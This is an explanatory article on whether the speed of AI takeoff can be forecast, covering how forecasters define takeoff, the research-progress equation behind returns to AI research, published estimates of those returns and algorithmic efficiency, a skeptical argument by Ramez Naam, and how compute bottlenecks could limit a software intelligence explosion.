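# Can the speed of AI takeoff be forecast? Returns to AI research, compute bottlenecks and the limits of the models

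## What is being forecast, and the equation behind it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them, and takeoff speed is how fast that happens. This is separate from AI timelines, which concern when human-level systems will arrive. Someone can expect those systems very soon and still expect a slow takeoff. Most recent work on takeoff concerns one mechanism, the use of AI to do AI research, and uses mathematics from the economics of innovation.

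AI research is already partly automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, though they still fail at some research tasks and need people to step in. Nobody knows how much faster progress will get as the automation nears completion. A fast takeoff would leave less time to notice danger and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

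Forecasters express takeoff speed either as the time AI takes to get from one stated capability level to another, or as the number of years of earlier progress that AI compresses into one year.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The time between two levels means little until the forecaster names the levels, and forecasters haven't agreed on which ones to use. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff by the share of the economy's cognitive work that AI could do. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) covers only what happens inside an AI developer once it has automated its own research. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from automated coding. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), by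 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is a more recent forecast.

| Forecast | Start | End | Stated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020 | AI could automate 100% of them | About 3 years |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder: AI can replace an AI project's entire coding staff | Superintelligence: AI leads the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters: 30% for under 1 year, 60% for under 3 |
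| Davidson and Houlden | AI can replace each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast | None; the result is progress within one year | About 60% for more than 3 years of progress, about 20% for more than 10 |
| Patel | AI matches the best humans at AI research | AI matches the best human experts in every field | End reached by 2030, possibly in 2027 |

Davidson's figure of three years and Lifland's 60 percent chance of less than three years refer to different intervals. Davidson's starts when AI could do a fifth of all paid cognitive work and ends at human parity. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the source of the three-year figure, adds that Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a further year. Lifland's interval starts with full automation of one skill in one project and ends at superintelligence. Because the intervals differ,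 comparing the two numbers doesn't show whether Davidson and Lifland agree about the future.

The starting point for measuring takeoff can also change within a single group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in November 2026, bases its headline forecast on the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Takeoff is shorter when measured from this later milestone, even if the forecasters' views have not changed.

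To tell whether two forecasts in different units disagree, one has to be converted into the units of the other, which takes a chain of guesses. Davidson and Houlden tried this with *AI 2027*, whose median forecast was eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher. They first estimated that the distance between those two systems was equivalent to a hundred-million-fold climb in rank among human experts. They then borrowed an estimate that such a climb takes a million-fold increase in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a fixed level of capability requires). Effective compute had recently grown about tenfold a year, so a million-fold increase equaled six years of progress at that rate. Adding the next stage of the scenario gave ten years of progress in 13 months, and their own model put the chance of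 anything faster at about 20 percent. The calculation is very rough, as they acknowledge.

Other definitions measure effects on the world. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff and defines the latter as the time it takes annual GDP growth to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent, though Davidson calls such start and end points "pretty arbitrary". The AI researcher Paul Christiano avoided fixed endpoints by defining takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both "AGI" (AI that can do virtually all human cognitive tasks) and "superintelligence" too vague to serve as markers. Cotra would instead measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics make in each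 calendar year.

AI's capabilities and its impact can grow at very different speeds. Regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could hold the economy back for decades while AI systems improve within months. The reverse could also happen. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines takeoff speed as the growth of the economy after human-level AI has matured. By that definition, the economist Robin Hanson expects an extraordinarily fast takeoff, with output doubling every few weeks or months, but no intelligence explosion. The discussion below covers capabilities, mainly the capability to do AI research, because the feedback loop runs through it.

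### From better AI to more research and back

In the classic 1965 statement of the idea, I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human intellectually could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) instead treated the outcome as an open quantitative question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on whether each neutron leads on average to slightly fewer or slightly more than one new neutron.

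Today, the loop would start with a company training an AI system that can do research and running many copies of it. The copies find better algorithms, training methods and data, which let the company build a more capable system or run an equally capable one on less hardware. Either way, the same chips supply more research labor for the next round of improvements. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, which slows the loop.

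Compute enters this loop in three places, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat each as a separate input:

- Training compute goes into producing the final model.
- Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas.
- Inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as AI researchers.

The split matters because more of one kind of compute does not automatically make up for a lack of another. A company might have enough inference compute to run millions of AI researchers but not enough experimental compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while the other 90 percent went to experiments and other training that never reached a public product. They found no data on the share that goes to AI systems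 doing research.

Chan and colleagues convert inference compute into an equivalent number of human researchers. OpenAI can generate roughly 10^13 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, each day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researcher-equivalents, which Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems do. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

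A workforce of that size would speed up research at once, but that alone doesn't mean research would keep getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration only when AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labor or compute. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call the acceleration a software intelligence explosion when better software drives it on a fixed stock of hardware. They single out this case because new software can be used almost immediately, whereas chips have to be manufactured.

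Full automation of research does not guarantee such an acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Good on this point. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, AI researchers produce one burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

Authors use the phrase "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances compressed into months, though they admit that a precise definition is tricky. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. A process could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

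### The law of research progress

The equation behind most of these forecasts comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe innovation in whole economies. Let A be algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple yardstick for it: between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, so on this measure A rose 700-fold. Let R be research effort. Then

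dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves. On the right, δ is a constant for the basic productivity of research. The exponent λ, the parallelization penalty, is usually at most 1. It measures how much a field loses when more researchers work at once, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only 41 percent. The exponent β, idea difficulty, is above zero and measures how fast further improvements become harder to find.

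Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If effort stays constant, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. With β = 0.5 the growth rate drops to 71 percent of its earlier value each time. A human workforce of fixed size would therefore make slower and slower proportional progress, and steady progress needs a growing workforce. How fast must it grow? For the growth rate to stay constant, the gain from R^λ has to cancel the loss from A^(−β), which happens when A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. That ratio is the returns to research:

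r = λ/β

Under steady growth, cumulative effort (all the researcher-years so far) doubles as often as current effort does. So r is also the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same relation by integrating the law, which shows that A^β grows in proportion to accumulated research, after discounting for duplicated work.

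Up to this point R has been human effort, which grows for reasons outside the equation. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes AI labor as compute multiplied by efficiency. With compute fixed, effort is then simply proportional to A: a doubling of efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting a multiple of A in place of R turns the growth rate into

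growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Everything now depends on the sign of λ − β.

If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and progress continues, but the growth rate falls as A rises. If the two are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential at a constant rate. If λ is larger, r is above 1, and each gain in efficiency adds more research labor than the increased difficulty uses up. Growth then accelerates without outside help, and in the equation A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A would literally become infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited, so r must eventually drop below 1. The claim that matters in practice is that r could stay above 1 over a very large range of capability.

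Substituting A for R is exactly right if A measures the efficiency of running AI systems. If A measures the efficiency of training them, doubling it yields a better system but doesn't change the number of copies. Treating that as equal to doubling the workforce is an assumption that Chan and colleagues themselves call potentially questionable. The substitution also ignores experimental compute, and there is a large, separate dispute over whether scarce compute would stall the loop.

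From here on, r means λ/β, but the notation varies between papers. Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. The two versions of r are easy to confuse because both equal 1 at the same threshold, but they generally differ elsewhere. For example, λ = 1 and β = 0.5 give 2 as a ratio and 1.5 as Ord's exponent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes the threshold as φ + λ > 1, where φ stands for 1 − β. Davidson and Houlden's r is λ/β multiplied by a factor below 1, because research in their model takes compute as well as labor.

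### Ten doublings

A worked example with β = 0.5 and a first efficiency doubling that takes 4 months shows how much r matters, and when. Four months is close to the recent pace without full automation; Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months. Under the law, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024, or about 1,000.

| r | λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First 1,000-fold | Next 1,000-fold |
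|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 98 months | 557 months |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 56 months | 111 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 40 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 13 months | 12 days |

Whether r is above or below 1 matters most in the long run. At r = 0.8, a million-fold gain takes about 14 years, and the next million-fold gain takes far longer. At r = 1.2, the first million-fold gain takes less than four years, and the equation gives an infinite value after five. The difference is much smaller over the first 1,000-fold gain, which takes 56 months at r = 0.8 and 30 months at r = 1.2.

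That first stretch is already a lot of progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a 1,000-fold increase corresponds to three years of AI progress, about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Whether r exceeds 1 therefore matters less for forecasting the first few years after automation than such a sharp threshold suggests, though it is nearly all that matters for forecasting how far the process eventually goes.

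The example also shows how hard it would be to tell from early data whether r is above or below the threshold. The second doubling takes 4.3 months at r = 0.8 and 3.7 months at r = 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of recent algorithmic progress across the whole process of building a model. These range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which means doubling times of 6.6 to 3.6 months. This 3-month uncertainty about the current pace is several times larger than the 0.6-month difference an observer would need to detect.

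Nor does r alone fix the speed. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) makes this visible by rewriting the exponent λ − β as β(r − 1): how quickly the doublings shorten depends on β as much as on the distance of r from 1. An r of 1.5 with β = 0.2 gives exactly the same curve as an r of 1.2 with β = 0.5. Chan and colleagues work with a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.39, at which ten doublings take about 18 months from a first doubling of 4.5 months. Halve β while keeping r the same, and they take more than 26. (Their λ is 1.40, above the usual ceiling of 1. Taken at face value, this would mean that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they get in each other's way.)

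The table assumes that progress starts at roughly today's pace, but automated researchers would arrive in very large numbers, and progress would probably jump before any feedback had time to build. Davidson and Houlden treat this initial speed-up as a separate parameter, with a range from 2 to 32 times the recent pace and a median of 8. Every time in the table is divided by this factor. With a speed-up of 8, the first 1,000-fold gain takes about 12 months at r = 0.5, when progress is slowing throughout, and just under 4 months at r = 1.2. Even the slowing case would bring three years of progress in one year, which most people would call a fast takeoff. The two parameters are not fully independent, because the low λ behind r = 0.5 in the table would also reduce how much a sudden increase in researchers could achieve. But even a much smaller jump would change the total times more than moving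 r from 0.8 to 1.2 does.

A takeoff forecast based on this law needs at least r, β and the initial speed-up, along with some idea of how long r will stay near its starting value. None of these has a firm measured value, and published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forecasters still give probabilities. Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of progress will happen in one year, and their paper lists "garbage in, garbage out" among its limitations. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Can anyone put a meaningful probability on the speed of takeoff when these inputs are barely measured, or does the evidence support only something weaker, such as a range or a set of scenarios?

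## Measuring the returns to AI research

Nearly all published values of r come from dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, because nobody can observe r directly. Both growth rates are hard to measure.

### Why the ratio of growth rates gives r

Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of effort. Under the law of research progress, growing effort pushes g_A up at the rate λ · g_R, and growing efficiency pulls it down at the rate β · g_A:

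yearly proportional change in g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

On a steady growth path the left side is zero, so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Cunningham et al. and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* both derive the ratio this way. The advantage is that it can be calculated without δ or separate values for λ and β. The rates are continuous, so a quantity that doubles every year grows at ln 2 = 0.69 and one that triples grows at ln 3 = 1.10. If efficiency quadruples each year while effort doubles, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort, and r is 2.

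When progress is speeding up, the ratio underestimates r by the yearly proportional change in g_A divided by β · g_R. This may matter in practice. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research institute Epoch AI, finds that the best score on the institute's capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Suppose growth in algorithmic efficiency sped up by that much over two years while effort tripled annually. A measured ratio of 1 would then mean a true r of about 1.6 if β is 0.5, or 1.3 if β is 1. The correction requires β, which the shortcut was meant to avoid. It also assumes that growing effort caused the speed-up. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If those were a lucky find that made all research more productive, δ rose and the uncorrected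 ratio may be about right.

A second difficulty is that labor and compute have grown together, so the data don't show which of them produced the gains. Cunningham and colleagues address this by averaging the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. They reason that a company would already have moved a dollar from chips to salaries if doing so produced more progress, so spending shares reflect how much each input contributes, or at least how much the company thinks it contributes.

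They cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, that the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year, and that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff has grown 2.3-fold a year, then with staff weighted at one third and chips at two thirds, research effort has grown about 2.9-fold a year. If efficiency has tripled each year, r is 1.0. Measuring effort by staff alone gives an r of 1.3.

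But even 1.0 is too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which compute stays fixed and only the labor part of the bundle grows. If labor kept its one-third weight, the relevant return would be about 0.3. Whether it would keep that weight depends on how easily labor can replace compute, which can't be determined from growth rates alone.

Headcount is also a poor measure of labor. Cunningham and colleagues point out that total staff includes people who don't do research, and they would like companies to publish figures by seniority and role. Fast-growing companies may also be hiring less experienced people, in which case headcount overstates the growth of effort and the ratio understates r. Headcount also omits some contributors, such as AI systems and the outside firms that supply training data. If their contribution has grown faster than staff, headcount understates the growth of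 effort and the ratio overstates r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

### The published estimates

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects the main published values of r and adds its own, which is slightly above 1. The lowest value it collects comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which studied computer chess. The highest single figure comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which looked at language models and computer vision.

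| Source | Data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of machine learning and computer science | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, then adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

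The estimates share authors and data, so the fact that most of them lie above 1 is weaker evidence for an r above 1 than it appears. Davidson and Houlden say that both their paper and the earlier one by Eth and Davidson draw heavily on work by Besiroglu and colleagues, and Ho is an author of the estimates in three of the five rows. Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and its lower end is 1.07. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and call for experiments.

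Eth and Davidson compared the pace of software progress in each field with the growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which means that r is probably above 1.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate shows how much judgment can go into a single value. They start from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments to get from past research by humans to future research by AI.

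| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also allows more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains made after the main training run | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Larger hardware no longer opens up new, easy improvements | 1.7 |
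| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Together, the two upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9, and the three downward ones divide it by 3.4. The final value of 1.2 is close to the starting value of 1.4 only because these large adjustments happen to nearly cancel.

The 9/16 correction is the ratio of two measurements of progress on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halved every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found 16 months. The doubling for capability rests on weaker evidence. Small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Using 1.7 instead would give a final r of 1.0, and using 2.5 would give 1.5.

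Davidson and Houlden then set the range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, with equal probability for equal ratios. Those choices alone put 58 percent of the probability above 1. Their estimate of a 60 percent chance that progress will at first accelerate after automation therefore mostly reflects their judgment about the middle and width of the range.

### How fast has algorithmic efficiency grown?

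The ratio's numerator is more disputed than its denominator. The standard figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly 3-fold a year. This estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) included some later training in their statistical model and got a similar result, which Cunningham and colleagues give as 3.5-fold and Epoch AI as 3-fold.

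Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. Its main method gave 6-fold a year, and two alternatives gave 10-fold and 20-fold. In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of 10-fold when all training is counted.

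The next table turns each figure into r, for effort that doubles or triples each year.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Stated interval | r if effort doubles | r if effort triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 (95%) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5-fold | 2–40 (95%) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2–50 (95%) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
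| Epoch AI (Ho, 2026) | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

If effort triples each year, 3-fold progress gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, exactly on the threshold, and 10-fold progress gives ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1, well above it. The low end of Ho's interval, 2-fold, gives 0.6, and the high end gives 3.6. So even with the denominator fixed, Ho's uncertainty about the numerator covers nearly the whole range of published values of r.

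Changing the estimated yearly gain from 3-fold to 10-fold about doubles estimates of r under the ratio formula, because r depends on the logarithm of the gain. Ho writes that the change should raise them "several-fold". Ho also isn't sure that 10-fold applies to earlier years, since progress may have sped up when companies began to put more work into post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one. If it did, dividing the new rate by the growth of effort in an earlier period will give too high an r.

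The estimates differ so much because there are few good data points. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks stop being informative within a few years. One common method picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it over time, and fits a line to their training compute. With few models, this can give implausible results. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that pair implies a gain in compute efficiency of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

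The main alternative is to fit an equation that links capability to compute and time, but the result depends on the equation chosen. Ho's model assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. This is false, and Whitfill argued that correcting it could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, finds algorithmic progress of 16- to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. This measures how fast later developers can reproduce a capability others have already reached. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make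 up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a big improvement on them. The commenter expected the method to agree with earlier work if those two models were left out.

Catching up is also easier than leading because a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That counts as a 30-fold efficiency gain if the compute used to train the teacher is ignored. But distillation by itself does not give the leading company a better model than the teacher it already has, so the catch-up rate is probably the wrong numerator for calculating the returns to research that matter for takeoff.

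Training efficiency may also be the wrong numerator, because the size of an automated workforce depends on what models cost to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* bases one estimate on prices for open models, which anyone may download and run. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it finds that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. That is close to the oldest training figure and well below Ho's 10-fold, but it is based on a small set of models over about a year and a half.

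### If outsiders have overestimated training compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company has clarified that this figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov cautions in a reply there that the largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

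If recent models used less compute than researchers assumed, r is probably higher than estimated. Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from a model's capability relative to its compute, so a model that used less compute must have better algorithms than they thought. Suppose efficiency appears to have tripled each year for two years, a 9-fold gain. If the latest model actually used a third of the estimated compute, and the estimate for the earlier model was right, the gain was 27-fold, or 5.2-fold a year. With research effort tripling annually, r rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

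The size of the error matters less than whether it has grown. If outsiders had overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the growth rate and r would be unchanged. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, which fits an upward revision. But if some of these models learned from the outputs of larger ones, part of their apparent efficiency is due to compute used on the larger models.

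The denominator would change less. Chips not used for final training runs were presumably available for experiments, but final runs seem to take a small share of compute. In 2024, they used an estimated 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute. If they had used a third as much, the share left for other uses would have been about 97 percent instead of 90.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

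The most prominent recent skeptical argument comes from the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects very fast AI progress but no runaway, and estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains on AI metrics bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing down. Naam also sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far.

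The point about resources is correct, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Steady growth takes exponentially growing effort whether r is 0.5 or 3. Showing that r is below 1 would require evidence that efficiency grows more slowly than the effort behind it, and rising budgets alone don't provide that.

The absence of a runaway so far is also weak evidence, because humans still do much of the research. The pace of progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled after April 2024, but this is inconclusive, since a new training method could have caused it without AI speeding up research.

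Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is a more serious challenge, and it draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues. In that model the loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, r
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 percent
- the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent

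They set r at 1, because progress and effort both triple each year, and the third quantity at about 6.5. The second must then be at least 0.15, meaning that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index must make research at least 15 percent more productive. To estimate its current value, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI, and spread that gain over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025. This gives about 9 percent per point, so the product of the three quantities is a little under 0.6.

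That falls short by a factor of less than two, even though Naam uses the same model. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold speed-up very likely too high, and a lower figure gets close to Naam's result. For the loop to be 5 to 10 times too weak with r at 1, the true speed-up over those 16 points would have to be about 1.3 to 1.6. This is plausible, since technical workers in a survey they also cite put their own gains at 1.4- to 2-fold.

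The conclusion depends just as much on the numerator, the disputed amount of progress. If we use Ho's figure of 10-fold progress instead of 3-fold, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15 percent per point to about 7 percent. The 9 percent from the Anthropic survey would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration today. With 6-fold progress, the loop would fall just short of the threshold. If Naam's estimate also assumes an r near 1, the higher r would reduce the shortfall from a factor of 5–10 to roughly 2.5–5, and the loop would still be too weak.

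Cunningham and colleagues also expect the second quantity to rise as AI gets better at research. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This seems the best reply to Naam, because a measurement of today's loop, in which AI does only part of the work, may be a poor guide to a fully automated one. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published and introduced the essay, finds the case cogent but thinks that it rests on many assumptions and that it is too early to know whether it is right. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and asks for better data.

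### Signs of a bad estimate

A reader can catch many weak estimates of r without redoing the statistics. The easiest check is whether the two growth rates come from the same years and the same field, since they often don't. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges dividing efficiency gains measured from April 2024 to November 2025 by staff growth measured largely since late 2022. Staff grew particularly fast after ChatGPT's release, and research takes time to produce results, so this kind of mismatch can raise or lower the estimate.

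Another sign is that changing one data point or definition changes the result a lot, as with the two inefficient models behind the 60-fold figure. An interval calculated within a single method doesn't capture this sensitivity. The main estimates of yearly progress all have wide intervals, but switching methods within *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* still moves the central value from 6-fold to 20-fold.

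Another way to check a yearly rate is to multiply it out over a longer period and ask what could have produced the total. Ho applies the 10-fold-a-year guess to the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. This implies a gain of nearly a million-fold, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gap, but isn't sure the numbers add up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. By testing key innovations and surveying the literature on others, they could account for less than 100-fold at small scale, and much of the rest appears only when training runs get larger. An estimate that credits the whole gain to researchers will make r too high.

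Some estimates of r imply values of λ or β that may be hard to believe. Since λ is normally at most 1, an r of 2.1 requires β to be below about 0.5. An r of 3.7, which comes from 60-fold progress and a tripling of effort each year, requires β to be below 0.27. Combining that r with the β of about 1 that Chan and colleagues use would require a λ of 3.7, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 13 times as fast.

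## Measuring whether research labor can replace compute

An r above 1 leads to a software intelligence explosion only if extra labor can keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips. Skeptics doubt that it can, because researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. A million AI researchers with no extra chips could speed up research by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early, but these gains would end once they were using the chips about as well as anyone could. Progress would then slow, because each further improvement takes more experiments to find.

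The strength of the compute bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labor can replace compute. Nobody has measured σ well for AI research, and small differences in it lead to very different forecasts.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

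Here K is experimental compute, L is research labor, and Y is the research effort they produce together, which takes the place of R in the law of research progress. Set all three to 1 at today's levels. The weight α then gives the current importance of compute: 1 percent more compute raises effort by α percent, and 1 percent more labor raises it by 1−α percent. (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also has a σ, but it describes how easily one research task replaces another, which is a different quantity.)

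When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. With unlimited labor, the labor term disappears and leaves

Y = α^(1/ρ) · K

No amount of labor can raise effort above this ceiling. With α = 0.5 and K = 1, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^α · L^(1−α), the Cobb–Douglas case. Effort then has no ceiling, though each added unit of labor raises it by less than the one before.

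| σ | ρ | Effort with 2 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor | Effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1.41 | 18 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 32 | no ceiling |

A company that doubled its research staff would have to measure the effect to within 1 percent to tell σ = 0.83 from σ = 0.91, and no available data on AI research come close to that precision. Yet σ = 0.83 limits the speed-up to 32-fold, while σ = 0.91 limits it to about 1,000-fold.

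Giving compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of spending, lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8 at σ = 0.83 and from about 1,000 to 58 at σ = 0.91. The parallelization penalty lowers the maximum pace of progress further. With λ = 0.5, a 32-fold increase in effort makes progress less than 6 times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what σ implies for a software intelligence explosion in the long run:

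- If σ is above 1, the explosion requires r above 1.
- If σ equals 1, it requires r(1−α) above 1.
- If σ is below 1, it requires β below zero, so that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a human workforce of constant size could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

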